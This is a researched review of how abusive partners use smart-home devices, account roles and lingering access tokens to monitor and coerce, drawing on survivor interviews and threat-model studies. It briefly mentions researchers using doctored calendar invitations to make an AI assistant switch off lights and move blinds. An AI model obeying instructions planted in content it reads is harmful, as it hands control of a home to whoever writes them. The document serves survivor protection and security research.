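# Smart-home devices and shared accounts as tools of coercive control by intimate partners

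## Coercive control and who holds control in a connected home

In smart-home abuse, one partner uses internet-connected household devices, such as cameras, locks, thermostats and speakers, to monitor, harass or restrict the other. It is a form of technology abuse, which also includes abuse through phones, computers and online accounts. It is usually part of coercive control, a sustained pattern of monitoring, restriction, intimidation and isolation by which one partner takes away the other's freedom. Much of it requires no hacking, because the abuser often bought the device, set it up, or was given permission to use it before anyone in the house saw a reason to object.

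*It's the Equivalent of Feeling Like You're in Jail* (Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues, 2023) takes its title from an interview with a survivor of partner abuse, who was describing a house with cameras, a connected garage door and an alarm system. A garage-door log shows when the door opens and an alarm log shows when somebody disarms the system, so a person who can read both knows when the survivor goes out and comes back. When the survivor left, they switched off the alarm's notifications, which made the departure harder for the partner to notice. The survivor had trouble getting official help. They had no proof of anything, and found that nobody cared about paperwork from a person who was not bleeding or visibly bruised.

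### What coercive control means

In his 2007 book *Coercive Control*, the American sociologist and forensic social worker Evan Stark argued that states fail abused women because they define domestic violence as separate incidents (recounted in Katz, 2015, *Beyond the physical incident model*). Fitz-Gibbon, Walklate and Meyer (2020), in *Criminalisation of Coercive Control*, find the idea in earlier work by Dobash and Dobash (1979) and Schechter (1982), and note that Stark framed coercive control as a "liberty crime". Hanna (2009), in *Paradox of Progress*, likewise reads Stark as arguing that it threatens a woman's freedom and autonomy.

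*Coercive Control* (Stark and Hester, 2019) restates Stark's separate definitions of coercion and control. Coercion is "the use of force or threats to compel or dispel a particular response", while control means "structural forms of deprivation, exploitation, and command that compel obedience indirectly". When the two occur together, the result is a "condition of unfreedom" in which the person feels trapped.

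Drawing on Stark, a research brief from CREVAWC (2022), a Canadian centre for research on violence against women and children, describes control as monopolising vital resources, dictating choices, regulating the small details of a partner's behaviour, and cutting her off from the support she needs to make up her own mind. In a connected home, these vital resources include heat, light, the front door and the internet connection. Whoever administers them can restrict his partner's access without confronting her.

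Coercive control is a pattern of behaviour rather than a single assault, and institutions built around single events tend to miss it. Stark and Hester describe research on policing in Northumberland in which officers treated each complaint as new, so that a man was no more likely to face criminal sanctions after his fiftieth offence than after his first. Each incident looked minor on its own. The pattern is even harder to see when the abuse involves smart-home devices, because a single change of temperature or glance at a doorbell camera looks insignificant.

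Researchers disagree about whether the definition of coercive control should include violence. Some reserve the term for the most devastating kind of partner violence, some use it for psychological abuse without violence, and some define it by its aim and result, whatever the means. Stark and Hester hold that coercive control is not a type of violence, and suggest that in perhaps as many as a third of cases people become trapped without any notable violent incident. The best evidence they cite comes from 965 separated couples in court-ordered mediation in Arizona. Of the women who reported forced sex, escalating violence or threats to their lives after separation, 80 per cent had lived with moderate to high coercive control, and little or no physical violence, during the marriage. Couples in court-ordered mediation are not representative of couples in general, so the figure may not apply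 elsewhere. Still, it is evidence that letting a partner keep his login to the cameras after he moves out may be dangerous even if he never hit anyone.

### Telling it apart from a quarrel

Partners constrain each other in many ordinary ways, and most arguments about a thermostat are not signs of coercive control. Even violence can occur outside a controlling relationship. A CREVAWC brief uses the term "situational couple violence" for violence that arises from anger or frustration, with no intent to control. It cites Canadian figures in which 60 per cent of people who experienced a controlling pattern of violence feared for their lives, compared with 9 per cent of those who experienced situational violence.

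Stark and Hester review studies of divorcing mothers that draw a finer distinction. The mothers most often described "constraint through commitment", in which one or both partners limited themselves or each other to keep the marriage and the parenting going. Shared calendars and phone location left on for the school run would fit this pattern. A minority described "constraint through force", in which their husbands' controlling behaviour started early, grew, and was not tied to any particular dispute. These women spoke of feeling imprisoned, some after they had physically separated.

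Together, these definitions give a three-part test. The first part is whether there is a pattern, either because the same act recurs or because the device is one of several means of control. The second is what the other person is no longer free to do, such as sleep, go out, have a friend over or leave. The third is what she fears will happen if she refuses. According to CREVAWC, a person subject to coercive control obeys because she believes she will be punished if she doesn't. She must find the threat credible, but nobody has to carry it out.

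The same smart-home command can be part of an ordinary disagreement or of coercive control, depending on whether the other partner can override it without being punished. Suppose a husband uses an app at his office to set the heating at home to 17 degrees. If his wife turns it up, he grumbles over dinner, and they do the same the next day, they are having a disagreement. But if she sits in her coat because he took her car keys for a week the last time she touched the dial, his command is part of coercive control.

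The test has weaknesses. A device's log can record a command but not fear, so evidence for the third part almost always has to come from the survivor. The test also fits covert watching poorly, because a woman who doesn't know about the camera isn't complying with anything, and her fear begins only when she starts to wonder how he knows what he knows. Covert watching is still technology abuse. AIFS, the Australian Institute of Family Studies, observes that there is no single agreed definition of coercive control but that most accounts involve conduct intended to dominate, and intent is very hard to infer from a device's settings. Some legal scholars whom Stark and Hester cite also worry about separating coercion from the everyday way men manage how women cook and clean. Similarly, in many households the man handles the technology and nobody is afraid.

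The first two parts seem clear enough in the opening case, since several devices tracked the survivor continuously and the survivor felt jailed. The published account mentions no specific threat, but the survivor took care to silence the alarm before leaving, which suggests they expected trouble.

### How a connected device works

A connected device has a sensor, which measures something such as movement or temperature, or an actuator, which does something such as slide a bolt or dim a lamp. Many have both. The device sends its readings over the home's internet connection to a cloud service, which runs on computers that the manufacturer operates or rents elsewhere. The service stores the readings, applies the users' rules, and sends commands back. People reach it through an app or a web page. The account records which devices are linked to which user and what each user may do.

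When someone taps "unlock" in a smart-lock app, the app sends a request with proof that the phone has signed in to an account. If that account has permission for the lock, the service forwards the instruction and a motor turns the bolt. Usually, none of these steps establishes where the person is, whether he still lives there, or whether anyone in the home agreed. Some products process commands inside the home without a cloud service, but they generally rely on the account's permissions too.

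A resident who sees a smart lock's bolt move cannot tell from the hallway who moved it. eSafety's *Internet of Things (IoT) and coercive control* (2026), a guide from Australia's online-safety regulator, criticises many smart devices for lacking a light or other signal that a sensor is active and an easily found list of the people who have access. A phone or computer has one operating system overseeing it, but a house may contain a dozen devices from several makers, and Stephenson and colleagues point out that no central authority monitors or controls them all.

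### Owner, member, guest and the person with no account

Makers use different names for the roles people hold on a device, and exact permissions vary by product. The usual arrangement looks like this.

| Role | Can normally see | Can normally change |
|---|---|---|
| Account owner | Live data, stored history, the list of users, billing | All settings, the password, and who else has access |
| Invited member | Live data and often the history | Everyday controls, such as temperature or a camera's recording; seldom the owner's access |
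| Guest | Little beyond the function in use | One function, often for a limited time, such as opening a door with a code |
| Person with no account | The device itself and any light or sound it gives off | Buttons, switches, sometimes spoken commands, and the plug |

The roles describe people's relation to an account and don't show much about who lives in the house. A woman who spends all day in front of the sensors may well be in the bottom row. She can unplug the devices, which people in the other roles may not be able to do. But an abuser who loses his camera feed will probably notice, and if he lives there he will see that the camera is off.

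The partner who sets up the devices generally becomes the owner. Stephenson and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Christine Geeng and Franziska Roesner, who found that the person who installs the devices has the most control over them and may deliberately restrict the other residents. That person may have no bad motive at the start, since someone has to enter an email address during setup.

However, an abusive partner doesn't need to be the owner. A member's permissions are enough to watch a camera or make the lights flicker, and ownership mainly determines who can stop it. Members can sometimes hide what they have done, too. When Stephenson and colleagues wrote, Ring doorbells kept a record of live viewing for paying subscribers, but the record did not identify the viewer, and any user of the camera could delete it.

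Accounts also overlap. Another survivor in the same study had an Amazon account connected to all the smart-home devices, but the doorbell was also connected to the partner's separate Ring account. After the separation, Amazon told the survivor that unlinking it would require the partner's Ring password. So a person can appear to own a device in one app but need a partner's cooperation to control it in another. eSafety warns that shared IDs, family accounts and secondary user profiles can also leave someone else in control until a person finds and removes that access.

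### The interface-bound attacker

Security engineers usually start from a threat model, a statement of who might attack a system and by what means. The attacker they have in mind is normally a stranger. In *A Stalker's Paradise* (2018), Freed, Palmer and colleagues reported on focus groups in New York with 39 survivors and interviews with 50 professionals who work with survivors. They heard mostly about people using products in the ordinary way. They called this kind of attacker the "UI-bound adversary", where UI is short for user interface; "interface-bound attacker" means the same. He signs in successfully and then has the privileges of the regular user. He exploits no flaw in the software and uses no forensic tools, so he can do only what the screens and settings allow, which in a home is a great deal.

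Defences that work well against strangers can fail against an intimate partner. A password protects an account only while one person knows it, and 28 participants in the study described survivors sharing theirs as a sign of trust while the relationship was good. Security questions ask for details a spouse knows, such as a mother's maiden name or a first pet. Another 26 participants spoke of abusers "hacking" into accounts, and Freed and colleagues found that abusers usually did this by guessing from such personal knowledge. Two-factor authentication, which asks for a code from a second device, can lock out the survivor instead of the abuser. One survivor could not recover her account because the codes went to a phone number her abuser controlled.

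An abuser who owns a partner's device or account doesn't need to guess the password. Twenty participants described abusers who had bought and paid for the devices their partners used. One woman's husband had put her phone in his own name, and when she asked the phone company to change it, the company refused. From the company's point of view this was correct procedure, because the system is meant to protect the owner's wishes. Freed and colleagues observe that earlier research on account sharing assumed that an account's main user was also its owner, which is often not the case in abusive relationships.

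Some abusers simply demand access. Participants reported threats such as "Give me your password or get out of my house," and some described physical force. Strong encryption doesn't help someone who is forced to type in the password while the abuser stands there. Locking him out is also risky, because he may become frustrated and escalate in some other way, and unlike a stranger, he can confront the victim in person at home.

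The concept doesn't cover everything. Abusers also hide trackers and cameras, and some install spyware, although in Freed and colleagues' data only three accounts of spyware were confirmed, while fifteen participants suspected it. These numbers may be too low, because survivors and caseworkers infer the method from its effects and would have the most trouble detecting an abuser with real technical skill. Still, research has focused heavily on technically skilled attackers, and Stephenson and colleagues complain that most academic work on the security of connected devices overlooks partners altogether. The more striking demonstrations tend to involve outsiders. In one example from eSafety's discussion of AI, researchers used doctored calendar invitations to turn off lights and move blinds, which a partner with the app could already do.

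### Who does this, and to whom

Most documented abusers are men and most survivors are women. eSafety and AIFS both describe this pattern in coercive control. According to CREVAWC, men and women are about equally likely to use situational violence, but men are more likely to use coercive control. The technology studies alone cannot establish these proportions. All 39 survivors in Freed and colleagues' focus groups were women, recruited through a city's domestic-violence centres, which male survivors may be less likely to visit.

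There is less research on same-sex couples, and its findings conflict. Stark and Hester report a British study of 746 lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender people in which coercive control took broadly similar forms across sexualities and "mutual" abuse was not typical. A smaller study of 184 gay men and lesbians found nearly three times as many couples in which both partners used violence and control as couples in which only one did. Stark sees coercive control as bound up with inequality between the sexes, and considers the evidence too weak to say how it works elsewhere. This uncertainty may matter less for devices, since an account owner has the same permissions whatever the sex of either partner. But the threat behind those permissions would differ, because in the British study physical violence was more typical of male abusers and emotional abuse was more typical of women who abused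 women.

Men are survivors too, of abuse by women and by other men. Children live with the same locks and cameras as their parents, and Katz, who interviewed children together with their mothers, applies the idea of coercive control to the children's experiences. Abusers can also use children to gain access to the home. Freed and colleagues heard of at least ten cases in which an abuser gave a device to a child he shared with the survivor, which let him monitor a home he had left. He is legally entitled to contact his child, so the mother may have no right to take the device away.

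## What device and account settings allow one member to do

Researchers can learn a good deal about smart-home abuse without meeting survivors. They can use a test account to check who can open a camera's live picture, who can delete its history, and what the rest of the household can see of either action. Other researchers start from a threat model and ask what a person with given permissions could do. Both approaches help explain how an interface-bound attacker, who uses only the screens and settings available to him, can do so much.

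### Threat models with a partner in them

Engineers usually build a threat model from a checklist. The best-known one covers confidentiality, integrity and availability, so a designer asks who could read the data, alter it, or cut off access to it. Microsoft's STRIDE lists six threats: spoofing (posing as another user), tampering, repudiation (being able to deny one's own actions), information disclosure, denial of service, and escalation of privilege (gaining rights beyond one's own).

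Work in this tradition mostly tests how well a product resists technical attack. Brown, Tuptuk and colleagues tried jamming, interception and password cracking on nine doorbells sold in the UK (*Systematic evaluation of security attacks to household consumer smart doorbells*, 2025). All nine met the British requirement for unique passwords, but a unique password doesn't protect someone from a partner who knows it.

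In their 2020 article *Privacy Threats in Intimate Relationships*, Karen Levy and Bruce Schneier explained why the usual assumptions about privacy threats fail at home. In couples, families, friendships and caring relationships, the likely intruder may have the other person's phone within reach and some power over its owner. The article is a conceptual survey and did not test products.

Julia Slupska and Leonie Tanczer (2021) drew up a threat model for partner violence involving connected devices. As Turk, Talas and Hutchings summarise it in *Threat Me Right* (2025), the model covers ownership-based access, compromise of accounts and devices, harmful messages, exposure of information, and gaslighting (making someone doubt her own memory or sanity). By their count, STRIDE covers only two of these, compromised accounts and exposed information. It misses ownership-based access because it is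 a checklist for catching people who exceed their rights, and it has little to flag when an owner stays within his.

Turk and colleagues propose a checklist of their own, HARMS, named after its five headings:

- **Harassment** means causing distress through the system.
- **Access and infiltration** means gaining or extending rights over it.
- **Restrictions** means reducing what another user can do.
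- **Manipulation and tampering** covers blackmail with information from the system, as well as false evidence and altered settings.
- **Surveillance** means observing others without their knowledge.

Applying HARMS to a voice-controlled speaker such as an Amazon Echo or Google Home identified abusive messages read aloud, alarms late at night, and an owner setting up another adult's account as a child's so that parental controls apply. Applying STRIDE to the same device identified tampered hardware, fake software updates, and a laser that can imitate voice commands. Both identified changes to the owner's calendar. Harassment was the only HARMS category with no counterpart in the older checklists.

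This is a reasonable argument for using both, but the test was limited because the people who designed HARMS ran the comparison themselves, on one kind of device. It is still unknown whether a product team that had never thought about domestic abuse would find more problems with HARMS than without it.

### When in the relationship a permission matters

Research on technology abuse often divides the relationship into three phases: physical control, when both partners can reach the devices; escape, when one tries to keep access and the other to end it; and life apart. Simon Parkin and colleagues used such phases in a 2019 analysis of the usability of shared smart-home devices. Drawing on this work, Tanczer, Parkin and López-Neira note in *‘I Feel Like We’re Really Behind the Game’* that many smart devices have only a restricted user interface, and that security advice for one phase often conflicts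 with advice for the next. For example, removing a partner's access is sensible once he has gone, but it could provoke him while he is still in the house.

Alshehri, Ben Salem and Ding (2020), in *Are Smart Home Devices Abandoning IPV Victims?*, thought that this division started too late. They proposed four phases from the survivor's perspective: acquiring the devices, recognising the abuse, acting on it, and living apart. They put acquisition first because the imbalance begins when one partner sets up the device and becomes its owner. They added recognition because a survivor may not know about the abuse. In their example, a husband confronted his wife about a private conversation with her mother that she didn't know he had heard.

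Alshehri and colleagues assumed that the devices and the network were secure, with no bugs or intruders. Their attacker is interface-bound, meaning someone who uses only the controls the device offers its users, so better conventional security would not remove the harms they describe.

### Five functions

Most of what these studies describe depends on five functions. The table gives the usual case, and products differ.

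| Function | Ordinary purpose | What an account owner can do to another member | What she can see of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote command | Warming the house before coming home, letting in a visitor | Change the heat, light, sound or locks around her from anywhere | The effect, but often not who caused it |
| Live viewing | Checking on a parcel, a baby or a pet | Watch or listen to her as things happen | Perhaps a light or a sound while it lasts, sometimes a log entry |
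| Activity history | Finding out who rang or why the alarm went off | Piece together her movements and plans, and sometimes delete signs of his own activity | As much as her role allows, often without names |
| User management | Giving family and guests suitable access | Downgrade or remove her, or add someone else | That something has stopped working, but not always the full list of users |
| Location sharing | Arranging lifts, finding a lost phone | Follow where she goes | A setting on her phone, if she knows where to look |

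**Remote command.** A smart speaker often links to other devices, so one account can control the lamps and the thermostat. The owner can also set up a routine, a stored rule that runs at a given time or after a given event, so he doesn't have to be awake or holding his phone when something changes. Turk and colleagues note that changes made remotely or by routine can leave the other person doubting her memory or even her sanity. If the bedroom goes cold at three in the morning, she may have no way to tell whether he did it, an old schedule did it, or the boiler is failing. She can turn the thermostat back up, but the next command will override her setting.

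Owning the account can also put a survivor at risk. Spoken commands to a smart speaker run through the primary user's account, so if the survivor is that user, her partner can use the speaker to send messages, buy things or change her calendar in her name. The account history could then make it look as if she had done it herself.

**Live viewing.** In May 2026 the news aggregator HeadTopics reported that researchers at University College London had found doorbells that could stream live video without clearly alerting the people in view. In some systems a blinking light was the only sign, and once the viewing stopped there was no record or notification. The report is second-hand and omits the product names and the number of devices tested, so it is weak evidence about how common the design is. It is consistent with an earlier finding by Stephenson and colleagues that Ring's log of live viewing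 did not identify the viewer.

A camera's light helps only someone looking at the camera at that moment. On a doorbell, the light faces the street, so a woman in the hallway wouldn't see it. A log would be more useful to her because she could check it afterwards, if her account role let her open it and nobody had deleted the entry.

If a camera leaves no trace of viewing, an abuser can believably claim to be watching even when he isn't, because his partner can't check. Akhil Polamarasetty, a doctoral researcher at UCL, makes a similar point about hidden devices in Rowe's *Researchers seek to learn about hidden device detection*. An abuser may falsely claim to have a tracker, which can be enough to make a survivor suspect everything in her home.

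Cameras sold for covert use are a separate problem. *Sneaky Spy Devices and Defective Detectors*, a 2023 study by Ceccio and colleagues, surveyed online retailers and found over 2,000 different devices that someone could use to spy on a partner, many of them explicitly advertised for it, according to *Supporting Socially Constrained Private Communications with SecureWhispers* (2025). A household camera is harder to object to because it sits in plain view, everyone knows what it is for, and the survivor may have wanted it too.

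**Activity history.** A speaker keeps a record of what people have asked it, and it may also give access to reminders and calendar entries. A door sensor or camera records comings and goings. Until recently, finding out what a camera had recorded usually meant watching the clips, but newer products automate more of this. The latest Ring doorbell can recognise faces, describe events, trace a person's movement over an aerial view, and send alerts about "unusual events", according to Biometric Update's *How domestic technology is normalising biometric surveillance*. *Google Home cameras will soon recognise you through your fashion sense* (Hall, 2026) reported in June that Google's cameras would soon also recognise people by their clothing.

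A front-door camera probably records the people who live there more often than anyone else, though Biometric Update's column is mainly about people in the street. If the camera's list of entries only reports motion, someone suspicious of his partner has to open each entry to learn much. If the entries include names and descriptions, he can review a week of his partner's comings and goings in a minute, and with alerts he doesn't have to check the list at all.

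A fuller log, with a name against every action, could help the survivor prove who turned off the heating, but it could also reveal who asked the speaker for the number of a refuge. Both risks apply in a shared home: STRIDE lists a user's ability to deny an action as a threat, while LINDDUN, a privacy checklist, lists the inability to deny one.

**User management.** An owner uses this function to control who can use the other four. He can invite a relative, limit a lodger to the front door, or remove an old flatmate, and he can limit or remove his wife's access in the same way. He could also give her a child's account. The restrictions on these accounts are a real safety feature, and the speaker cannot detect that the user is an adult. She would notice that some requests no longer worked, but might well think the speaker was faulty. An owner can also give other people access without her knowledge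 by sharing his login or adding accounts.

Help Net Security's *Connected homes* reports on a review of the privacy policies of leading smart-home brands sold in the US and the EU. Most vendors made the device owner responsible for protecting bystanders' privacy. The bystanders were mainly passers-by, but a partner without an account is in much the same position, except that she lives in the house.

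**Location sharing.** The Mayor of London's *Tech-enabled violence against women and girls is a global emergency* (2026) lists account settings, cloud backups, family plans and vehicle systems among the ways to monitor a person's movements and routines. None of these is a dedicated tracker. A family plan, for example, exists to share a bill or subscription but may include location sharing.

Location sharing is often the easiest of the five to see, since the setting is on her own phone and she may have agreed to it. It continues until she withdraws permission, which is difficult to do because her partner will probably notice when her location disappears from the map. Even after she turns it off, the door sensor still records when she leaves, and the camera may show which way she turned.

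### Why access can survive a password change

Changing the password after a separation often fails to keep a former partner out, because a password is only one of several ways to access a device.

When a person signs in, the service usually gives the app a token, a stored proof of identity, so that he doesn't have to type the password every time. Only some services cancel all existing tokens when the password changes, so a partner who has moved out may still be able to watch the living room camera on an old tablet.

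An invited user has his own account and password, so even if the owner's password is changed, he keeps his access until someone removes him from the list.

Linked services are the hardest to keep track of. When a household connects its lock to a voice assistant, the lock's maker gives the assistant's service its own token for exchanging commands with the lock. Whoever controls the assistant's account can then work the lock without knowing the lock's password. The survivor in the previous section whose doorbell was tied to both an Amazon account and a partner's Ring account faced this kind of arrangement.

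Suppose a woman changes the password on her camera account on the day her husband moves out. He might still have a signed-in tablet, his own invited account and control of the speaker linked to the camera. To shut him out, she would have to end the tablet's session, delete the invited user and unlink the speaker, possibly in three menus and two companies' apps. If she misses one, he can still view the camera, though she may think the new password has shut him out. Turk and colleagues point out that someone who can use a shared, signed-in device may also be able to authorise a new account for himself, which would let him back in.

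Someone who sets up a home's cameras can keep access to them for months without the household noticing. Khaleej Times' *UAE home security cameras* (2026) describes a man who helped a family install cameras in 2023, set up the app and connected it to their phones. Eight or nine months later, a fault in the recording system led the family to discover that he still had access. He admitted watching the footage and said he had kept access as a backup in case they had technical trouble. The family had never given him their login details and still don't know how he arranged it. This man was not a partner, but in many homes a partner installs the devices.

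### Possible and common are different things

An inspection shows what a permission allows on the day of the test, and a later software update can change that. The result is the same for every home with the same product, whether or not anyone there is afraid, so it does not show how often people use these functions to frighten a partner.

Alshehri and colleagues rated three ways of stalking a partner by the effort, risk and benefit for the abuser. They rated following her in person as high in effort and risk, and using her phone or computer as medium in effort and high in risk. They rated smart-home devices as low in both and high in benefit, because the abuser can act from a distance and delete the history, and concluded that the devices are "an ideal tool". The researchers based these ratings on their own judgement and did not measure effort, risk or benefit.

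The British support workers whom Tanczer and colleagues interviewed between 2018 and 2020 rarely heard of smart-home abuse, though they should have seen it often if the ratings were a good guide to behaviour. Most of the technology abuse they dealt with still involved phones. Some thought their clients didn't own smart-home devices. Others suspected that the abuse was happening and their clients hadn't noticed.

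## What survivors and advocates report in interviews

Inspecting a product shows what its settings allow, but researchers have had to interview people to learn what partners have done with those settings, how survivors found out, and what happened when survivors tried to stop it. The early interviews dealt mostly with phones and online accounts, and most of the abuse people described took very little skill.

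### Attacks that take little skill

Freed and colleagues held 11 focus groups with the 39 survivors, eight in English and three in Spanish, and interviewed the 50 professionals separately. They sorted the reported attacks into 27 types under four headings: using ownership of a device or account, breaking into one, sending harmful messages, and exposing private information. Even the most advanced attacks relied on ready-made spyware, trackers or message-spoofing services that anyone could find online.

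The interviews included 47 accounts of location tracking, often through services meant for finding lost phones, watching over children or meeting friends. Forty-nine participants mentioned harassment on social media. Twenty-seven, possibly including some of the same people, described abusers who controlled the survivor's accounts, often because the couple shared a mobile family plan. The phone bills gave the abuser details of the survivor's calls, which survivors said they hadn't known when they joined the plan. These numbers can't be read as rates, since more than half of the participants were professionals drawing on many clients' cases.

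The methods didn't seem simple to the survivors, though they may have been. At least seven said the abuser always got back in, no matter what they did or what new accounts they opened. Some credited him with almost magical powers because they couldn't otherwise explain what he knew. None of the 89 participants had used antivirus software or any similar tool to check a device.

The harm could also become physical. A case manager described a man who had tracked his partner's phone to the building where the case manager worked and kicked in the front door. An attorney said a client put up with harassing messages because she thought reporting them would put her in more danger. Only one of the 39 survivors said she still lived with her partner, so the focus groups provide less information about the choices of survivors who do.

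### Thirty-nine instances

Between June 2022 and April 2023, Stephenson and colleagues interviewed 17 advocates and three survivors specifically about connected devices. They recruited them through eight support organisations in the American Midwest and Northeast, and used "advocate" broadly to include attorneys, technology consultants and directors of services. The researchers showed participants pictures of common smart devices to help them remember cases. For each incident, they asked which device the abuser had used and in what way, how the survivor had detected it, what she had tried to do about it, and whether the couple were living together.

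The study has 39 instances, each a combination of one survivor, one device and one type of abuse. A survivor whose partner watched her through a video doorbell and flickered the lights would account for two. The study covers the wider category of IoT abuse, so it includes trackers and cars as well as household devices.

| Type of abuse | What the abuser did | Participants who mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
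| Hidden trackers | Concealed a tracking device in a car, bag or toy | 14 |
| Hidden cameras | Filmed the survivor at home without her knowledge, and sometimes posted the footage online | 13 |
| Known cameras | Spied through a camera, doorbell or baby monitor that she knew about | 11 |
| Environmental harassment | Disturbed her through the heating, lights, television or speakers | 7 as published, 6 without a duplicate |
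| Activity logs | Followed her movements through alarm, garage-door or lighting records | 5 |
| Retained camera access | Went on watching after moving out | 4 |
| Data tracking | Monitored viewing history, browsing or calendar entries | 3 |
| Access restriction | Cut her off from devices, the internet or the house | 2 |
| Car app | Located her through the app for her smart car | 1 |

The paper gives seven participants for environmental harassment but lists one advocate twice, which leaves six.

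Abusers had to place hidden trackers and cameras themselves, but most of the other types of abuse involved everyday products. One man learned from a smart speaker when his partner would be at the grocery store and confronted her there. Another abuser kept a survivor awake by flickering the lights and raised her energy bill by changing the temperature. Some abusers showed a survivor's nude photographs on smart displays and televisions. One locked his partner out of her own home by changing the code on a shared smart lock.

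The ranking in the table is uncertain. Four of the advocates took part in the same focus group, and all four are counted in each of the three largest rows, so they may have reminded one another of similar cases. Thirteen of the 20 participants came from two organisations. Stephenson and colleagues warn that frequencies in such a small study could misrepresent what matters, and they mostly use words such as "some" and "about half" in their text.

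Most of the evidence is also second-hand. The advocates averaged 8.7 years' experience and could compare many clients, but they were recalling other people's experiences, sometimes after a single phone call. Only one of the three survivors appears in the table rows for known cameras, retained camera access, data tracking and environmental harassment. That survivor's doorbell was connected to the partner's Ring account, and much of the first-hand detail about household devices comes from their home. Fifteen of the 20 participants were white, 18 were women, and most were in the Midwest. The study describes how the abuse can unfold, but other groups may face obstacles that nobody in this sample mentioned.

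It also cannot show how common the abuse is, because participants had to have experienced it or worked with someone who had. Tanczer and colleagues recruited 34 people from British charities and public services, including the police, to discuss technology abuse in general, and they rarely heard of smart-home cases. This difference in recruitment could explain the contrast between the two studies, even without a rise in smart-home abuse between 2018 and 2023. People who knew little about technology abuse may also have declined to take part in the British study, biasing its sample. The standard risk checklist that many British services used had no specific question about technology, so a worker who followed it closely might never have asked.

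### How survivors come to suspect a device

Survivors often become suspicious when the abuser knows something he shouldn't. He may mention a private conversation that took place at home, and the survivor considers how he could have heard it until she thinks of the camera. Stephenson and colleagues heard about this kind of reasoning in most of their interviews, and it was enough to convince many survivors.

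For *Smart Homes, Smart Harms* (2023), Megan Knittel interviewed 22 people in Michigan who described themselves as survivors of abuse through connected devices, and analysed online discussions. Knittel calls their response "misuse forensics", in which they suspect that something is wrong, weigh the evidence and possible explanations, and then act. Stephenson and colleagues describe nearly the same sequence, but found that people move back and forth between the stages and that some act without ever identifying the device.

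One of Knittel's interviewees, whom she calls Maggie, separated from her boyfriend soon after their baby was born. He later secretly set up wireless cameras in her home while visiting his son. He seemed to get in touch whenever she left the house. If she took the baby to the clinic, he asked whether the child was ill, and if she went to lunch with her new boyfriend, he asked why his son was with this man. She wondered whether he was following her or had someone watching the house. Then her new boyfriend asked why she kept a camera behind the television. When she confronted her former partner, he said the cameras were for safety and wouldn't tell her how many there were.

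Maggie had noticed a pattern but found the explanation by luck, and this seems to be common. About half of Stephenson and colleagues' participants knew of accidental discoveries. A low-battery light revealed one hidden camera, and a Wi-Fi technician examining a router noticed hidden cameras connected to it. Another survivor saw the abuser's contacts on a smart speaker's display and realised that his account was still linked.

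Devices in plain view can escape suspicion for longer. One advocate said that clients found a camera less alarming than a tracker on their car. Another thought people overlook a household device because it has always been there and has always worked. Some abusers also lie about their access. The survivor with the Ring doorbell believed the partner's claim that he couldn't open it on his phone, but later found his phone among the authorised devices in the settings. In workshops that Leitão described in a 2019 study, survivors worried that abusers would use home security systems for surveillance. The accounts of the 11 participants who later described spying through known cameras suggest that these fears were reasonable.

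Other survivors first notice unexplained changes in their homes. Bowles's 2018 *New York Times* report, *Thermostats, Locks and Lights*, described women who had called helplines and shelters and said they felt as if they were going crazy. One said her air conditioner switched off without her touching it. Another said the code on her front-door lock changed every day, and a third kept hearing the doorbell when nobody was there. These women had less reason to suspect a partner than Maggie did, because an air conditioner can switch off through a fault, whereas a partner who knows about a clinic visit must have learned of it somehow.

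The workers Tanczer and colleagues interviewed saw this kind of confusion as one of the main risks of smart devices, especially after a separation. Few of them had dealt with such cases directly, so this was partly a prediction, but Bowles's callers had already described something very similar. Similarly, Encarni Iglesias, who heads a Spanish association against digital violence, says in El Español's *Pueden llegar a vigilarte por el comedero de tu mascota* (2026) that most victims have no idea at first and feel paranoid, then begin to notice that the abuser knows things he shouldn't.

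### Why proof is scarce

Stephenson and colleagues identified 21 barriers. Six make it hard to identify the abuse, and the other fifteen make it hard to stop.

| What the survivor is trying to do | What gets in the way |
|---|---|
| Identify misuse of a known device | The device gives no sign of abuse; people don't think of it as a threat |
| Find a hidden device | Its discreet design; having to search by hand; lack of expertise; outside services that may find nothing |
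| Stop the abuse by any means | Other abuse and upheaval at the same time |
| Change or remove a device | The abuser could notice; she may not know how; the device may be hard to do without; changes are inconvenient; the law or the maker may forbid them |
| Get outside help | No guarantee of a result; helpers without the right expertise; lack of money, time or trust; advocates who don't know where to send her |
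| Get practical advice from an advocate | The advocate's limited expertise, time and knowledge of the case |
| Take legal action | Officials may not see the abuse as illegal; court orders may not cover devices |

One advocate's client was sure that her partner was harassing her through a smart thermostat. She had no proof, but nobody else had control of it. Most participants described a case like this, in which the abuse was obvious to the survivor but she could get no evidence from the device. Typically, the app did not show which user had changed the temperature.

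When a device keeps a log, the abuser can often erase it. The survivor with the Ring doorbell said they would never know if their partner deleted a viewing record before they got home. An empty log is therefore weak evidence that nobody was watching, and the abuser may even use it to support a denial.

This also affects how far to trust the interviews. At least some of the 39 instances rest on a survivor's inference about who sent a command. She is well placed to judge, because she knows her partner's habits and what he has said to her, but she could sometimes be wrong. Researchers who rely on her memory have no better way to check.

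Some participants said that survivors had searched for hidden devices only by eye and hand, for instance by shining a torch to catch the reflection of a lens. Other survivors got help from friends, mechanics or the police, with mixed results. About half of the participants knew of outside services that had looked and found nothing, even after lifting a car to inspect its underside. An unsuccessful search often failed to reassure the survivor, who thought that the searcher might have missed something or that her partner was watching her by some other means. A couple of survivors got rid of their cars because they couldn't find the tracker they believed was there, and it is unclear whether there was one.

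If the survivor has no proof, other people may doubt her as well. One interviewee told Tanczer and colleagues that abusers often convince someone close to the survivor that she is making things up. According to El Español, some abusers change the time on clocks so that a woman misses important appointments and appears irresponsible in a custody dispute. If the devices can't show who changed the time, she has only her own account to offer as evidence.

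### Why removing access can be dangerous

Once a survivor has identified the device, they can unplug it, reset it or remove the abuser from the account. Most of Stephenson and colleagues' participants recalled someone who had disabled or got rid of a device. About half also warned that the abuser might notice, for instance through an email about the change.

When a survivor cuts off an abuser's access, he can undo the change or find a replacement. Police helped one woman remove a GPS tracker from her vehicle, but there was a new one days later, and she found more than ten over several months. An abuser may also retaliate in ways unrelated to the device. Many survivors therefore leave the surveillance in place and watch what they say and do. One advocate said that this choice, which an outsider might take for acceptance, is in some cases a matter of life and death.

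Some survivors look for a change that their partner is less likely to notice. After one client found an AirTag, an advocate advised her to leave it in one place instead of carrying it with her. The tracker would keep reporting a location without revealing her movements, and she would still have it as evidence.

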